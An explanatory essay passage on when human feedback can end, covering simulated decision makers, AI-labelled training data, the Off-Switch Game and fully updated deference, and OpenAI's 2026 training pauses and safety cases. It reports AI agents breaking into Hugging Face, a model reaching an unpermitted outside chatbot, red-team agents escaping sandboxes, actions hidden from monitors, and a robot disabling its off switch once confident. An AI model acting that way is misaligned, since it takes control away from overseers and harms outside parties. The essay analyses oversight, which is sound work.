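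ParetoChat needed far fewer solutions because it returns one per request, while the other methods can return several. With a nonlinear value function, it had the largest gap on all four types of problem, although the average gap never exceeded 3.5%. It was also slow, taking four to five minutes of computing per session in most tests.

The artificial decision maker could make up to 15 requests but usually stopped after about seven. Ceyhan then changed one sentence of its instructions to require at least 15 rounds. ParetoChat's gap fell from 4.2% to 1.7% with three objectives and from 6.5% to 3.6% with four. The quality of the result therefore depended partly on how long the simulated user kept making requests, which Ceyhan controlled through the prompt. The experiment doesn't show when a real manager would have stopped.

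In *Machine Learning-Based Decision-Maker For Benchmarking Interactive Multi-Criterion Decision-Making Procedures*, Yadav and Deb (2026) built an artificial decision maker for methods such as STEM and GUESS, which need more information than a formula that ranks solutions can provide. To supply it, they fix a target solution in advance. They then compare every Pareto-optimal solution with the target on each objective and label the objective "improve", "improve to a certain level", "satisfactory" or "may get worse". Two neural networks learn to reproduce these labels and the accompanying limits.

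Suppose the target is 240 late minutes, anything from 220 to 260 is satisfactory, and anything above 350 is unacceptable. The network would learn to classify 400 minutes as needing improvement, 300 as needing improvement to a certain level, and 140 as allowed to get worse. As Yadav and Deb emphasise, their machine doesn't need the target while it is running, but its training labels implicitly contain the target, so another manager's target would require new labels and new training.

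The experiment tested four interactive methods with this machine on eight problems, using four starting points per problem and at most 11 rounds per run. A run succeeded if every objective ended up at least satisfactory.

| Method | Successful runs, 2 or 3 objectives | Successful runs, 4 to 8 objectives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GUESS | 16 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| STOM | 15 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| STEM | 10 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
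| NIMBUS | 11 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Yadav and Deb note that GUESS also did well in earlier studies with people, and they take this agreement as support for their approach. But GUESS may do well with people and machines for different reasons. Miettinen and colleagues suspected that people do well with it because it is simple and makes them feel in control, which can't explain a neural network's success. Yadav and Deb also report that many runs ended early, particularly in STEM and NIMBUS, because the machine's requirements were too restrictive for the solver to find a new solution. A person who got the same solution twice would probably relax one of the requirements.

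All of these simulations start with a preference that researchers supply. It can be a set of hidden weights, a value function or a target. For their simulated raters, Asghari and colleagues used a larger reward model. Without a preference, the artificial decision maker would have no basis for its answers, and nobody could grade the result. A simulation can therefore show that a method finds a given preference quickly, but not what a particular manager prefers. Ceyhan's nonlinear tests are useful because they don't favour methods that assume a weighted sum. He describes value functions as benchmarking devices, not as models of everything that makes a person accept a solution.

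### Choosing from a written description

A program meant to replace the person still has to get the preference from somewhere. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a description that the person writes once. A language model then chooses among up to thousands of options without asking the person anything further.

In one version, LISTEN-U, the language model translates the description into weights, looks at the option that scores best and revises the weights. In the other, LISTEN-T, it picks one option from each of 24 random batches of 32 and then chooses among those 24. Jovine and colleagues tested both on two sets of flights, on headphones and on 4,938 possible university exam timetables. For each task, an experienced person wrote the description and separately ranked 11 to 16 of the best options.

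Both versions tended to beat the simple alternatives, including giving the language model the whole list at once. LISTEN-U did well when a weighted sum could represent the person's choices. To measure this, Jovine and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of weights and counted how often the winning option was on the person's list. The share was 34% for one flight task but only 0.15% for the timetables. When they removed strict requirements, such as a maximum price, from the headphones task, the share rose from 5.5% to 24.4% and LISTEN-U improved significantly. LISTEN-T did about equally well either way.

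Jovine and colleagues also gave the descriptions to other people and asked them to choose on the writer's behalf. Many of these people picked an option that wasn't on the writer's list, and LISTEN picked listed options more consistently. Only four people took part, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a language model can be at least as good as a stranger at following written instructions. The strangers' disagreement also suggests that the descriptions left a lot open. Neither a person nor a model can recover a preference that isn't in the text, though a follow-up question could. The researchers also needed the writers' rankings to measure how well LISTEN had done.

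### Using AI to label training data

When developers replace the person in AI training, they usually have a language model compare the responses. They give it a prompt, two responses and some instructions, and use its choice as if a person had made it. Anthropic introduced a well-known version, constitutional AI, in 2022. People set the objective by writing a list of principles, and a language model judged which response followed them better. These judgements replaced human labels for harmlessness, but people still provided the labels for helpfulness.

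AI labels are cheap and fast, but their errors are more likely to be correlated than those of human annotators. When a thousand annotators misread different questions, many of their errors cancel out, but one language model's misreading of a principle can affect every comparison to which the principle applies, and the policy learns to exploit it. The policy that kept winning comparisons with empty responses had an AI judge.

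A compromise is to let AI label the easy cases and send the hard ones to people. The benefit depends on whether the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose a language model labels 10,000 comparisons and gets 1,000 wrong, and people correctly relabel the 2,000 about which it is least confident. If those include 800 of the errors, 200 remain, an error rate of 2%. If the model's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, they include only about 200 of the errors, and the error rate is about 8%. Either way, this saves 80% of the human labeling.

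In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when language models learn from their own answers and some of those answers are wrong. They used maths problems, which have correct answers. To reduce the need for labels, a model answered each problem several times and treated its most common answer as correct. In tests with three Qwen3 models, performance first improved and then collapsed. The share of majority answers that were correct had been falling before the collapse, because training on a wrong answer made the model more likely to repeat it. When the researchers left out the problems with a wrong majority answer, training remained stable.

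The training signal for each answer is

(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards,

where the reward is 1 for a supposedly correct answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model answers a problem ten times. Six answers are "12", three are "15" and one is "9". If training treats "12" as correct, each "12" gets a signal of +0.82 and every other answer gets −1.22. If the correct answer is actually "15", each "15" should get +1.53 and the others −0.65.

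Wang and colleagues measure how harmful a wrong label is by the distance between these two lists of signals, which is 6.0 here. If "9" were correct, the distance would be 5.3. If none of the ten answers were correct, it would be 3.2, because every answer would get the same reward and the correct signals would all be zero. Correcting a label therefore tends to help most when the model sometimes finds the right answer but more often gives the same wrong one. In their tests, using a limited number of labels on the problems with the largest distances worked best. Training still collapsed when they chose problems in the other ways, including at random.

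Calculating the distance requires the correct answer, so in practice the method, CARE, has to predict it. CARE uses two small networks that take features such as the distribution and length of the answers as input. One estimates whether the majority answer is correct, and the other estimates the distance for problems where it probably isn't. CARE trains on the majority answer for the most reliable problems, obtains correct answers for those with the largest predicted distances, and drops the rest. With correct answers for 20% of the problems, it consistently did better than training on majority answers alone. Its results were much closer to those of training with all the correct answers, but didn't match them.

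This is good evidence that a few well-chosen labels can prevent a collapse, but the 80% saving may not carry over to preferences, because the answer to a maths problem doesn't depend on who is asked. CARE also uses its labels only on problems it has already flagged as unreliable, so nobody corrects a wrong majority answer if the first network is confident about it. Developers who use a similar method for preferences could reserve some human labels for randomly chosen cases that the AI rates as easy.

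### Would a good enough predictor make questions unnecessary?

Suppose a program can predict the delivery manager's answers almost perfectly from their emails and past decisions. Asking the manager would then seem a waste of time. People also make mistakes when they are tired or misread a question, so the program's answer might even be closer to what the manager would say after careful thought.

We can find out how accurate the program is only by comparing its answers with the manager's own. How much this matters depends on how often the program will be used. If the program gets all 59 randomly chosen test questions right, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 5%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 questions without a mistake. The manager needed to answer only two questions to choose tonight's plan, and good methods needed 14 to 49 in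 the tests with six objectives. For a single decision, it is therefore easier to ask the person than to check the program.

A developer who needs 200,000 labels can easily afford 299 test questions. The developer would have to repeat the test as the policy starts producing new kinds of output, but this would still cost much less than having people label everything. So the reply shows only that people have to answer some of the questions, not all of them. A predictor that seems confident still needs testing, because training can make a model give its most common answer more consistently even as that answer becomes less accurate.

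A low error rate isn't enough, because some errors do much more harm than others. If the predictor wrongly answers that the manager prefers D to B, the manager pays €200 more for a plan they like less. Random test questions will mostly miss the few comparisons that decide the outcome.

The computer could also enter the predictor's answers into the regret calculation. The minimax regret would then fall to zero without any human answers, but this would only prove that plan B is best under the predicted preferences. To prove that B is best for the manager, the computer still needs the manager's own answers that B is better than A and better than D. Even a perfect predictor can't reduce the number of answers needed for this proof. It can reduce the number of questions the computer asks to find B, which is a real advantage when there are thousands of plans.

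The evidence so far doesn't suggest that predictors are close to perfect. In the heart-transplant study, language models given people's answers and explanations predicted no better than a simple weighted sum. Future models may well do better, and the manager could then start each evening with the predictor's suggestion and the strongest alternatives instead of from scratch. If the manager rejects the suggestion, the predictor was wrong about that evening, however well it did in earlier tests.

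## Who decides when human feedback can end?

The delivery manager can reject a predictor's suggestion only if the software shows it before sending out the couriers. Software that can send them out by itself could skip this step. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when a machine that tries to do what a person wants does better by letting that person stop it.

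### What a veto is worth

In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off, which is worth 0. The robot tries to get the most value for the person, but it has only probabilities for U, because people can't write down exactly what they want.

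Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10, and the robot assigns probability p to +10. Acting at once is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) on average, or 20p − 10. A person who never makes mistakes allows the action only if it is good, so waiting is worth 10p. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e, which simplifies to 10(p − e).

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 5% of the time |
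| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

Waiting for an error-free person is always at least as good as acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any probabilities that the robot might have. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two choices, is

min{E[U given U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U given U < 0] × P(U < 0)}.

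The first amount is what the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting. At 60% these are 6 and 4, so the gain is 4. At 99% the gain is only 0.1. The result is a version of the standard decision theory theorem that free information can't make a rational decision worse on average.

The result changes if the person errs 5% of the time. When the robot is 99% sure its action is good, waiting is worth 9.4 and acting is worth 9.8, so a robot that maximises expected value will act without asking. The two values are equal when the robot is 95% sure, so in this example it should act once its own chance of being wrong is lower than the person's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this reasonable in some cases, such as a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

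Their model of human error is more realistic than a fixed 5% error rate. The person allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), the same kind of formula that reward models use for choices between two responses, and a higher β means more errors. With β = 3.4, the person is wrong about 5% of the time when the action is worth +10 or −10, but 43% of the time when it is worth +1 or −1. This formula and the normally distributed beliefs used with it are usually unrealistic, so *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and shows that the robot's best choice then depends on only five statistics.

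In all these versions, the veto is valuable only because it depends on what the person wants. If someone pressed the switch at random half the time, then at 60% confidence waiting would be worth 1 and acting would be worth 2.

Waiting also takes up the person's time. If each interruption reduces the value to the person by 0.2, the robot should ask when it is 60% confident, where an error-free answer gains 4, but not when it is 99% confident, where it gains 0.1. This is the same stopping rule that weighs a query's benefit against its burden, with the benefit measured in value to the person instead of bits. Feedback therefore ends once the robot is confident enough, without anyone deciding to end it.

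Designers could try to prevent this by making the robot less confident than the evidence justifies. If it treats a 99% chance as 60%, it will always wait. With a person who errs 5% of the time, waiting gives an expected payoff of 9.4, compared with 9.8 for acting without waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from. They conclude that too much confidence makes a system hard to correct and too little makes it ineffective.

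### A system with nothing left to learn

The robot waits because the person has information that it lacks. But it could also get that information by watching the person, reading what they have written or asking questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this as a limitation of their model. The robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs from these other sources and then decide whether to act. Once it has learned everything it can, it gains nothing by waiting for the person.

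This objection is called the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation) to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley). In the paper's example, an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure about the colour but not about making paperclips, so it has a reason to ask only about the colour.

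The delivery example has the same problem on a smaller scale. When the computer wrongly assumed a weighted sum, it certified plan D after one truthful answer, although the manager wanted plan C. If the computer had been able to book the couriers, nothing in its procedure would have required another question first. More answers don't necessarily fix a wrong preference model, because the computer uses that model to interpret them.

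Defenders of the approach can reply that a system should stop deferring to people once it has learned what they want, because otherwise a tired manager could overrule a correct decision. This is true if the preference model is right. But the system can be equally confident when the model is wrong, so we can't tell from its confidence whether the model is right.

A better reply is that uncertainty is still an improvement on a fixed objective. A system that is certain of its objective from the start never gains from a human veto, and loses from one if the human makes mistakes. An uncertain system gains from the veto while it is learning, which gives people time to discover that its preference model is wrong. How much time they get depends on how fast the system learns.

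Designers could also reserve some probability that the whole preference model is wrong, and not let any evidence reduce it. Suppose the robot is 99% confident that an action is good if its model is right, but the action is always bad if the model is wrong. The person judging the action errs 5% of the time. If the model is right, waiting for that judgment is worth 0.4 less than acting. If the model is wrong, acting is worth −10 and waiting is worth −0.5. Waiting is then better if the model has more than about a 4% chance of being wrong. Nobody can determine that chance from the data, which only show how well the model fits situations people have already judged, so someone has to choose a number, as with the regret tolerance.

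*Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*, a question on an online forum, points out that learning what people want may be the easy part. Even a permanently misaligned system would try to learn this, because the knowledge is useful for other goals. The Off-Switch Game assumes that the robot already wants to do what is best for the person, which is what AI developers are still trying to achieve.

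Uncertainty therefore gives a well-designed system a reason to accept correction for a while, but the veto can't depend on uncertainty alone. Someone other than the system has to be able to stop it, whatever it calculates.

### Three decisions in AI training

In the usual RLHF process, the developers, not the policy, decide when feedback ends. They make at least three separate decisions, and evidence that is sufficient for one can be useless for another.

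| Decision | Relevant evidence | What happens if it is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When to stop collecting labels | How much the last labels improved behaviour, according to fresh human judgements | The developers waste money or have to collect more labels later |
| Which checkpoint to keep | Fresh human judgements of several checkpoints | The developers release a worse model but can usually go back to a better copy |
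| Whether a run may continue | What the model has done or tried to do, and whether the safeguards work | The model may do damage that nobody can undo |

The first decision requires weighing the benefits of more labels against their cost, and the benefits are hard to measure. Suppose another 10,000 labels raise the win rate from 70% to 70.5%. To distinguish this from chance at the usual level of confidence, people would have to make about 67,000 new comparisons for each of the two versions. Checking whether the labels were still helping would therefore take far more judgements than producing them. This may be one reason researchers often just set a budget.

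A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Because of overoptimisation, the last checkpoint can have the highest predicted reward without being the one people like best. If people make 400 comparisons for each checkpoint, a difference between win rates of 68% and 61% is probably real, while one between 68% and 66% could easily be due to chance. The developers should also test the winner on new comparisons, since the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

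Neither decision settles whether training should continue. A model can have an excellent win rate while its agents are trying to escape their test environment. It can also do harm before anyone considers releasing it, because much of today's reinforcement learning lets models run code and use other tools.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI had to make this third decision twice in 2026. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack capabilities in the company's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework.

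On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI used the time to strengthen and attack its own research environments and to monitor more of its training. The largest planned run was still on hold. Before starting it, OpenAI wanted smaller training runs and evaluations to check its safeguards and provide more evidence of alignment, but it didn't publish how much evidence would be enough.

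The post also describes who can stop a run from day to day. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

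According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic, a rival developer, argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Axios noted that neither company was stopping.

The next pause followed an incident on 20 September. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that an internal model was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. It exploited a gap in the filtering of internet address requests to consult an outside chatbot, which its task didn't permit. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half more hours because an expected automatic stop didn't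 happen, which caused confusion. If the alert had the highest priority, the August rule required the teams to pause the run much sooner.

OpenAI then paused training and internal use of its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, with researchers supplying code and hints. The agents succeeded several times. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that they had escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company fixed the weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

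OpenAI decided for itself that these protections were sufficient, as Exame points out, and it accepts that future models may find other gaps. It had real evidence, since the tests found serious flaws that it then repaired. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found several vulnerabilities in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

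### Making the case before training continues

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI proposed a more formal procedure. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star", because new and unexpected behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to be as rigorous about AI as those industries are about their systems.

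The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports on guidelines for alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under these guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block the run. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its intentions from the monitors. Developers should also keep records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the deployment of the finished model.

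IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes a proposal under which each person reviewing the safety case should be able to veto the training run. The reviewers would include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for the run would be accountable for the safety case, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

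Separate vetoes help only if the reviewers can make different mistakes. Suppose a run is unsafe and each of three reviewers has a 20% chance of missing the problem. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. If they all rely on the same faulty test, they miss it 20% of the time, the same rate as a single reviewer. All the reviewers in this proposal also work for the company that wants to finish the run.

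By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access. OpenAI also says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

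Outside organizations got a larger role in the same month. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside, with access to some checkpoints, source code and training data. METR's two assessments focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. In its post on the agreements, OpenAI linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

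The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's September promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo's team of six will spend four months assessing claims such as "training did not incentivize subversion". OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. These terms are a real improvement on the company checking itself, but as described they let the assessors investigate and publish without giving them the power to stop a run.

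On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show their safeguards are sufficient before their models cross each capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. So at the start of December 2026, OpenAI still decided for itself whether its training could continue.

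### A safety case and a regret certificate

A regret certificate and a safety case both give someone a reason to stop checking and go ahead, but they support different claims. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the idea to development, and takes "safe enough" to mean that the system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk.

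| | Regret certificate | Safety case for a training run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | No available solution is better than the recommended one by more than the tolerance | Continuing the run under the stated conditions poses an acceptable risk |
| Main assumptions | The right formula, correct answers and an exact calculation | Tests that resemble the real run, safeguards that work as they did in the tests, and no important danger left out |
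| Who can check it | Anyone with the solutions, formula and answers can repeat the calculation, but only the decision maker can confirm the answers | Mainly the developer's staff and assessors with access to the model, its training and its safeguards |
| When it needs renewal | When the options or the person's preferences change | When the model's capabilities, its tools or the training environment change |

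A regret certificate covers every rival on a defined list or in a defined set. A safety case can't do this, because nobody has a list of every way a model could escape. Suppose 1,000 escape attempts all fail. If the attempts are independent and typical of what the model would do in training, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such attempts succeed. But a training run with a million attempts could still include up to 3,000 successes, and a later checkpoint may be better at escaping than the one tested.

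This isn't a reason to prefer regret certificates for training, because they and safety cases establish different things. A certificate can show that plan B is the best of four plans without showing that B is legal. A model left switched off would be very safe, so a convincing safety case doesn't show that a model is useful.

Regret certificates and safety cases also share a weakness. A certificate can be calculated correctly from the wrong formula, and a safety case can be argued well from a list that omits the one danger that matters. Someone has to look for what the argument leaves out, which is easier for people who didn't write it. This is a good reason to use outside assessors, even if they have no veto.

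### Whose risk is it?

Every safety case also depends on what counts as an acceptable risk. For tonight's delivery plan, the manager should normally set the regret tolerance, because the manager bears the consequences. That reasoning doesn't support letting a developer alone decide what risk is acceptable in a frontier training run, which can affect others. Hugging Face had no say in the evaluation that led to the attack on it, and according to The Straits Times, OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

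A developer can have accurate probabilities and still make the wrong decision when others would bear most of the damage. Suppose, with invented figures, that continuing a run is worth 10 to the developer but has a 2% chance of causing damage of 1,000, of which the developer would bear a tenth. The developer's expected loss is 2, so continuing looks worthwhile. The total expected loss is 20, so continuing isn't worthwhile overall.

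Lawsuits can make the developer pay for some of the damage. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". But a court usually acts after the damage, which may be more than the developer can afford to pay for.

Developers have good arguments for keeping the decision. They have the best information about their models and can stop a run within minutes, while a government agency might need weeks to understand the problem. A careful developer that pauses alone may also fall behind a less careful one, which OpenAI gives as a reason for common standards. But in September it said its proposed international standards were not meant as a licensing system or as mandatory checks before release, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα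 AI* (2026). National governments would decide whether to put them into law.

The speed argument applies more to stopping a run than to restarting one. A developer should be able to pause immediately without asking anyone. Before it resumes, there is usually time for an outside assessor to check the repairs, and a second opinion adds little delay if the pause lasts 11 days anyway.

### Outputs that people can't judge

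All of this assumes that people can recognise a bad output or a dangerous action, which becomes less likely as models take on work that few people can follow. Adding reviewers can help if they are unsure but right more often than not. If each has a 40% chance of choosing the worse of two outputs, and they err independently, a majority of 101 reviewers is wrong only about 2% of the time. But if each has a 60% chance of choosing the worse output, for example because it sounds more convincing, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. A reward model trained on those choices would learn the mistake more reliably with more labels.

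The recent evidence comes mainly from OpenAI. InfoCom reports that the company has found its models harder to monitor as their capabilities increase, so it wants the first capability threshold to depend on whether developers can monitor a model reliably. In September, OpenAI warned that people could lose practical control of AI development if they can no longer understand the automated research they are supposed to supervise. The finding is the company's account of its own models, the warning is a prediction, and neither measures how often people misjudge what they see.

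The incidents are firmer evidence, but of a different weakness, one that better judgement wouldn't have helped much with. On 20 September, a person was looking at the problem within minutes, but people didn't act quickly on the alert and the run went on for hours. The vulnerability that METR and Redwood found could have hidden actions from the monitors entirely, so people might never have received an alert.

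The Off-Switch Game implies that a robot should stop deferring to a person when its own chance of error is lower than the person's. As systems get better at a task and people find the work harder to check, this condition becomes easier to meet, but people also become less able to tell whether the system's confidence is justified. Under OpenAI's November proposal, by contrast, a developer should hold back a model that people can't monitor reliably rather than end the oversight.

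This would require a good measure of when a model is approaching a threshold. OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gives every correct next word a probability of one eighth, its perplexity is 8. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published figures, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from the company's internal code. Perplexity also doesn't directly measure whether a person can follow what the model is doing.

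Developers could measure that more directly by giving reviewers outputs with known flaws and counting how many they miss. This would estimate e, the person's error rate in the Off-Switch Game, for each kind of task. If reviewers missed 5% of the flaws in short programs but 45% in long ones, their feedback could still train a reward model for short programs, while the long ones would need automatic tests, more time or more expert reviewers. The method works only for flaws that somebody already knows about, so it would probably underestimate how much reviewers miss in work that no person could have produced.
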